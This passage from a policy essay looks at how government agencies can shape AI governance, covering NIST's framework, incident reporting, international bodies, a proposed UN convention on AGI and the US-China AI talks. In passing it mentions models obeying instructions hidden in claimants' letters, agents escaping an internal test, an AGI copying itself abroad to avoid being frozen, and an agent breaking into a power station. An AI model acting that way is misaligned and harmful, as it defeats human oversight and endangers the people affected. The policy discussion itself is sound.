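| October 2023 | NIST and a Singaporean regulator publish a "crosswalk", a table that matches the framework with Singapore's own testing toolkit |
| 2024 | Japan and NIST do the same for Japan's guidelines for business |
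| June 2025 | Texas passes an AI law that refers to NIST's supplement on generative AI |

The Texas law gave NIST's voluntary advice some legal force, something NIST could not have done itself. A company accused of breaking the law can defend itself by showing that it found the problem in an internal review while substantially following NIST's supplement or a similar framework.

The framework spread partly because it was easy to adopt. It is free, and it lists tasks without setting how strictly to do them, so a bank and a hospital can both use it. Because of the crosswalks, Singapore and Japan could keep their own documents. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley later used the same four functions in a guide for developers of general-purpose models. The guide covers much more severe risks than most of NIST's readers face.

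But a crosswalk shows only that two documents have matching parts, such as a request to test a system before use. It isn't evidence that a company in Singapore tested anything it would not have tested otherwise. The framework is also flexible enough that a company can follow it and still release a dangerous model, because NIST set no level of risk at which a developer must stop.

NIST's text can change for political reasons too. In July 2025 the White House asked the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Other governments can keep the parts they have already copied, which is one advantage of publishing a norm early.

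Few agencies have NIST's budget or its decades of experience with standards, but a small agency can still publish a test that others can run. The benefits office could release 300 invented letters, some with hidden instructions, and the mistakes a model made on them. Another office could repeat the test in a week. NASA pledged in 2021 to contribute to the discussion of AGI but published nothing like this with the pledge, so other agencies had little to copy.

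### Contributing at home

Agencies can give evidence to the legislature, which needs to know what AI does in practice as well as what companies promise. But in the United States, most agencies must first clear their testimony with the White House budget office, though a statute exempts the SEC and several other financial regulators. NASA is not exempt, so its officials could describe how Claude Code performed on the Mars drives but would struggle to tell Congress that the president's AI policy was wrong.

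Testimony about incidents is probably the most useful kind. Australian legislators learned from emails and text messages where the delays occurred in the Medicare case. An agency with no record of when it received a warning could not have helped them much.

Agencies can also write guidance together. In November 2023 the British and American cybersecurity agencies published guidelines on building and running AI systems securely, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. A supplier that sells in all 18 countries therefore has one document to read. To reach agreement, the agencies kept the advice fairly general, and much of it applies to any software. Joint guidance from agencies in one field, such as benefits offices, could be more specific because their work is similar.

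#### Sharing incident reports

NASA already runs one of the best-known systems for learning from mistakes, which covers aviation rather than AI. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots to report unsafe events, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. The next year NASA took over as a neutral party. Its staff remove names from each report before they share the lesson, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. People have sent in more than two million reports, and Britain and other countries have set up similar systems.

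NASA was suited to collecting pilots' reports because it knew aviation and could not punish anyone. The same qualities would help an agency that collected reports about AI, but anonymity would be harder to provide. A report of a misheard instruction over Denver could have come from any of thousands of pilots, whereas a report of a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test would immediately lead readers to suspect two or three companies.

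Reporting incidents to a neutral agency would work better among organisations that *use* AI. In hundreds of offices, a model might follow instructions hidden in a letter, and each office might prefer not to say so publicly. If they all sent reports to one neutral agency, its staff could notice that the same model had failed in 20 places. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common format for AI incidents with 29 criteria, so the offices would not need to invent their own form.

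The law probably needs to require developers to report safety incidents. California passed such a requirement in September 2025. Frontier developers there must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The office mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. It does not build AI and may need outside help to understand some of the reports, but it has staff who answer calls at night.

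#### Asking the public

NIST consulted widely for more than a year before it published its framework, but most replies to such consultations come from companies, researchers and campaigners. A person whose disability payments stopped by mistake is unlikely to read a draft on risk management. AI could make written consultations worse by producing thousands of plausible replies, as Bullock and colleagues fear.

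An agency could invite 30 randomly chosen claimants to spend a weekend on one question they can answer. Claimants know which decisions they would want to discuss with a person and how long they could manage without money if a system failed, but they have no special knowledge of when AGI will arrive. The results would carry more weight in a national debate than another statement of principles, and a flood of automated comments would not affect them.

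### Where agencies can speak abroad

International bodies that discuss AI differ greatly in whom they admit and what they can settle.

| Channel | Who may speak | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | 193 governments, usually through aviation officials; industry and unions as observers | Aviation standards, from which a government may depart if it gives notice |
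| Joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC, two standards organisations | One standards body per country, which can bring officials, company staff and academics | Voluntary standards |
| International network of AI institutes | Testing bodies and other representatives of nine countries and the EU | Shared methods for testing models |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent scientists, with comments from people whom governments nominate | Nothing; it summarises evidence |
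| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Nothing; it also summarises evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners | Nothing binding |

International bodies that cover a single sector, such as ICAO in aviation, are the most promising venue for agencies with strong technical expertise. When two thirds of ICAO's 36-member council adopt a standard, it takes effect unless a majority of all member states object. Aviation regulators already send specialists to the groups that draft these standards. If several regulators had tested an AI system that could replace a second pilot, their results could shape a rule for most of the world's airlines. ICAO could keep untested models out of the cockpit, although it could not tell OpenAI how to train them.

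ISO is slower, usually taking about three years to develop a standard. In December 2023 ISO and the IEC published a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and auditors can certify organisations against it. It has the same weakness as NIST's framework, because a company can have good procedures and still have a bad model. An agency's staff can join ISO's work through their national standards body. Companies can join the same way, and those that sell AI have more reason to pay for their staff to travel to meetings.

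The network of testing bodies is closer to the subject of AGI. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The new name fits the members' work, such as a joint exercise led by Singapore that tested how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu.

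A benefits agency can give its national institute real cases to use in tests, even though it can't join the network itself. These could include letters from claimants who mix two languages, which developers rarely have. The agency would first have to remove personal details or write realistic imitations.

#### The scientific reports

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. Over 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to comment on it, though the writers had the final say. The United States reportedly declined to support this edition after backing the first.

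The report makes no policy recommendations, by design. This helps governments with different policies accept the same evidence, but it also lets each government draw whatever conclusion it prefers. The report's quality is limited by that of the published research, so an agency can contribute by publishing careful accounts of incidents instead of keeping them internal.

The UN's scientific panel does similar work for a larger group of countries. *Governing AI for Humanity* (UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, 2024) recommended the panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025. No more than two of the panel's 40 members may share a nationality. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

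The Dialogue began with an informal launch in New York (Baerbock, 2025, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*). The resolution reproduced in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) scheduled the first two full meetings alongside existing conferences, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's co-chairs presented a preliminary report at a UN briefing the week before the Geneva meeting, which was due on 6 and 7 July.

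The panel and the Dialogue cover only non-military AI, which excludes some of the uses that worry people most. Their advantage is that they include countries that other initiatives leave out. The advisory body had found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance. A health ministry in one of those countries can use the Dialogue to describe a failing diagnostic tool, although nobody there can order the supplier to repair it.

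### A proposal for a UN convention on AGI

In *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, published in May 2025, a panel of experts that included Bengio asked the UN to go much further. The panel wrote it for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, which consists of all the Assembly's former presidents, as dw2 (2025) explains in *Governance of the transition to AGI*. The council can advise but cannot decide anything for the UN. Headlines such as NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* therefore gave the document more official weight than it had.

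The panel's chair was Jerome Glenn, a futurist who runs the Millennium Project, a research organisation. In an essay, Glenn (2026) sets out four measures for the General Assembly to consider:

- an observatory to track progress towards AGI and warn governments early
- international certification that an AGI is secure, doesn't deceive people and is aligned with human values
- a framework convention, with tiers of risk, stricter measures for the higher tiers, and "red lines" that developers must not cross
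- a study of whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible

Glenn argues that AGI could concentrate power, help people build weapons of mass destruction or escape human control, and that some of these outcomes would be irreversible. He adds that if well-meaning companies each believe they are more responsible than their rivals, each will feel morally obliged to reach AGI first, and all of them may cut corners. Unlike a promise by one company, an international agreement could remove that pressure.

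The timetable is a serious problem for the convention. When ChatGPT was new, Glenn estimated in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* that an AGI treaty and a system to enforce it might take "ten, twenty, or more years". In his 2026 essay, he cites a prediction by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that AGI could arrive within three to five years. He also argues that national licensing and a UN agency must be in place before anyone releases AGI on the internet. If all three claims are right, the treaty will come too late.

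A framework convention might be quicker to negotiate than a complete treaty, because governments first agree on an aim and add details later. Governments signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and a protocol limiting the chemicals that damage it only two years later. But few companies made those chemicals, substitutes were on the way, and the United States wanted a deal.

Certification is even harder. No laboratory can yet test whether a system is "aligned with human values", and people don't agree on the values. An auditor could certify narrower things, such as whether a developer protects its model from theft. Glenn's earlier paper suggested that audits would have to be continuous because an AGI could rewrite its own code, and that Interpol might freeze a system that failed an audit. It did not explain how Interpol could freeze software that had already copied itself to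 many countries.

The IAEA, the nuclear agency in Vienna, is not a very close model either. Its inspectors can count uranium, which is hard to make and can't be sent over the internet. Glenn acknowledges that AGI would be much harder to govern because, unlike uranium, it could be smarter than people and alter itself. Inspectors might be able to monitor the large computing centres that train frontier models, but finding every copy of a finished model would be far harder.

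The UN's advisory body considered a new AI agency in 2024 but did not recommend one at that stage. Governments accepted its more modest proposals within a year. A year after his panel reported, Glenn was still briefing the council of former presidents on the convention and the other recommendations (Glenn, *Artificial General Intelligence*, 2026).

The observatory has the best chance, because the UN could attach it to the existing scientific panel and agencies could supply it with results from their own offices. In an earlier paper, Glenn also asks whether governments should first try international rules in one field, such as health, and extend them if they work. Health agencies could begin such a trial without waiting for a convention if they limited it to AI that their hospitals use.

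### The United States and China

US opposition limits what any UN body can do about AGI. Kratsios argued against new international structures in September 2026, and Trump has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But his administration is willing to talk to China directly. The Treasury, which does not build AI, leads the American side of these talks, the most important bilateral ones on advanced AI.

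Treasury Secretary Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng first discussed AI during trade negotiations in New York in September, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

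It is unclear whether officials met that deadline, though Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives the 27th as the agreed date for the officials' dialogue, and on the 24th Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced that it took place.

When Trump and Xi met, they reached an understanding that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, Bessent revealed this in a television interview the next day, but none of the written statements included it. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but has little control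 over it. Trump also favoured safeguards "at least on a minimal basis", but when reporters asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

The incident channel could matter more. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power station, Beijing might take it for an attack. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would answer the call on each side.

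In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says the channel would require each government first to make its own companies report serious incidents, then to agree with the other on a threshold for passing them on. It would also need technical staff. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that closes a hospital.

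The hospital would notice first, then the local health authority. A diplomat in Washington could warn Beijing only if someone had passed the news upward quickly and with enough detail to show that AI was responsible. After the Medicare breach, a warning took nine days to get from an inbox at Services Australia to the prime minister's office. A crisis line would be of little use if warnings moved that slowly, so agencies can contribute to the talks with China by reporting faster at home.

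According to Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, people close to the Chinese negotiators wanted the November talks to settle similar questions: how to grade risks, which incidents to report, how soon to report them, and what happens if a government doesn't report one. Regulators in aviation, medicine and finance already know how to write a common scale for severity.

In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent also said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges may be easier for agencies that use AI than for those that test its most dangerous abilities. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting in the Capitol noted that China puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries than American companies do. Its hospitals and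 tax offices may therefore have much experience to compare, and sharing a method for catching wrong diagnoses reveals fewer secrets than sharing one for testing cyberweapons.

Rivals can cooperate despite distrust. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, when they trusted each other even less than the United States and China do now. A sceptic could say that rivals will share only what they can share without putting themselves at a disadvantage. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations allow. Three days before the November summit, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts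 to steer China-US relations* (2026).

### Mandates, secrets and missing institutions

An agency can't decide on its own to take part in these discussions. Foreign ministries normally speak for their countries, and a US agency must consult the secretary of state before it concludes an international agreement. It has more freedom to exchange technical information or sign a non-binding arrangement with a foreign counterpart, which is how most regulators cooperate.

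NASA faces a much stricter limit. Since 2011 Congress has used the agency's budget laws to bar it from working bilaterally with China, unless a law authorises the work or NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the work poses no risk of leaking sensitive technology. NASA could discuss AI with Chinese scientists at a large international conference such as COSPAR's, but it could not easily set up a joint project with China on how spacecraft should behave when their AI fails, even though both countries send robots to Mars.

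Security agencies restrict what others may share, often with good reason, because a precise account of a break-in could help someone repeat it. But they can usually let an agency say publicly what kind of system was affected, how long the intrusion went unnoticed and what would have stopped it. Triolo thinks that how well the two governments protect sensitive information will decide whether the US–China channel survives a period of tension.

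Many governments have no one to send to the technical meetings. Kenya is the only African member of the testing network, and most of the UN's 193 members have no body that can examine a frontier model. These countries may end up with norms that reflect the languages, laws and budgets of about ten rich governments. Officials who test a benefits chatbot in English, for example, learn little about how it treats someone who writes in Hausa.

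These governments can supply that evidence without a frontier laboratory. A social security office in Nigeria could ask its caseworkers to collect a few hundred questions in Hausa, record where a commercial model misleads people, and publish the results. The richer testing bodies could then add those questions to their own exercises, as they did with Kiswahili, and pay the office for the work.
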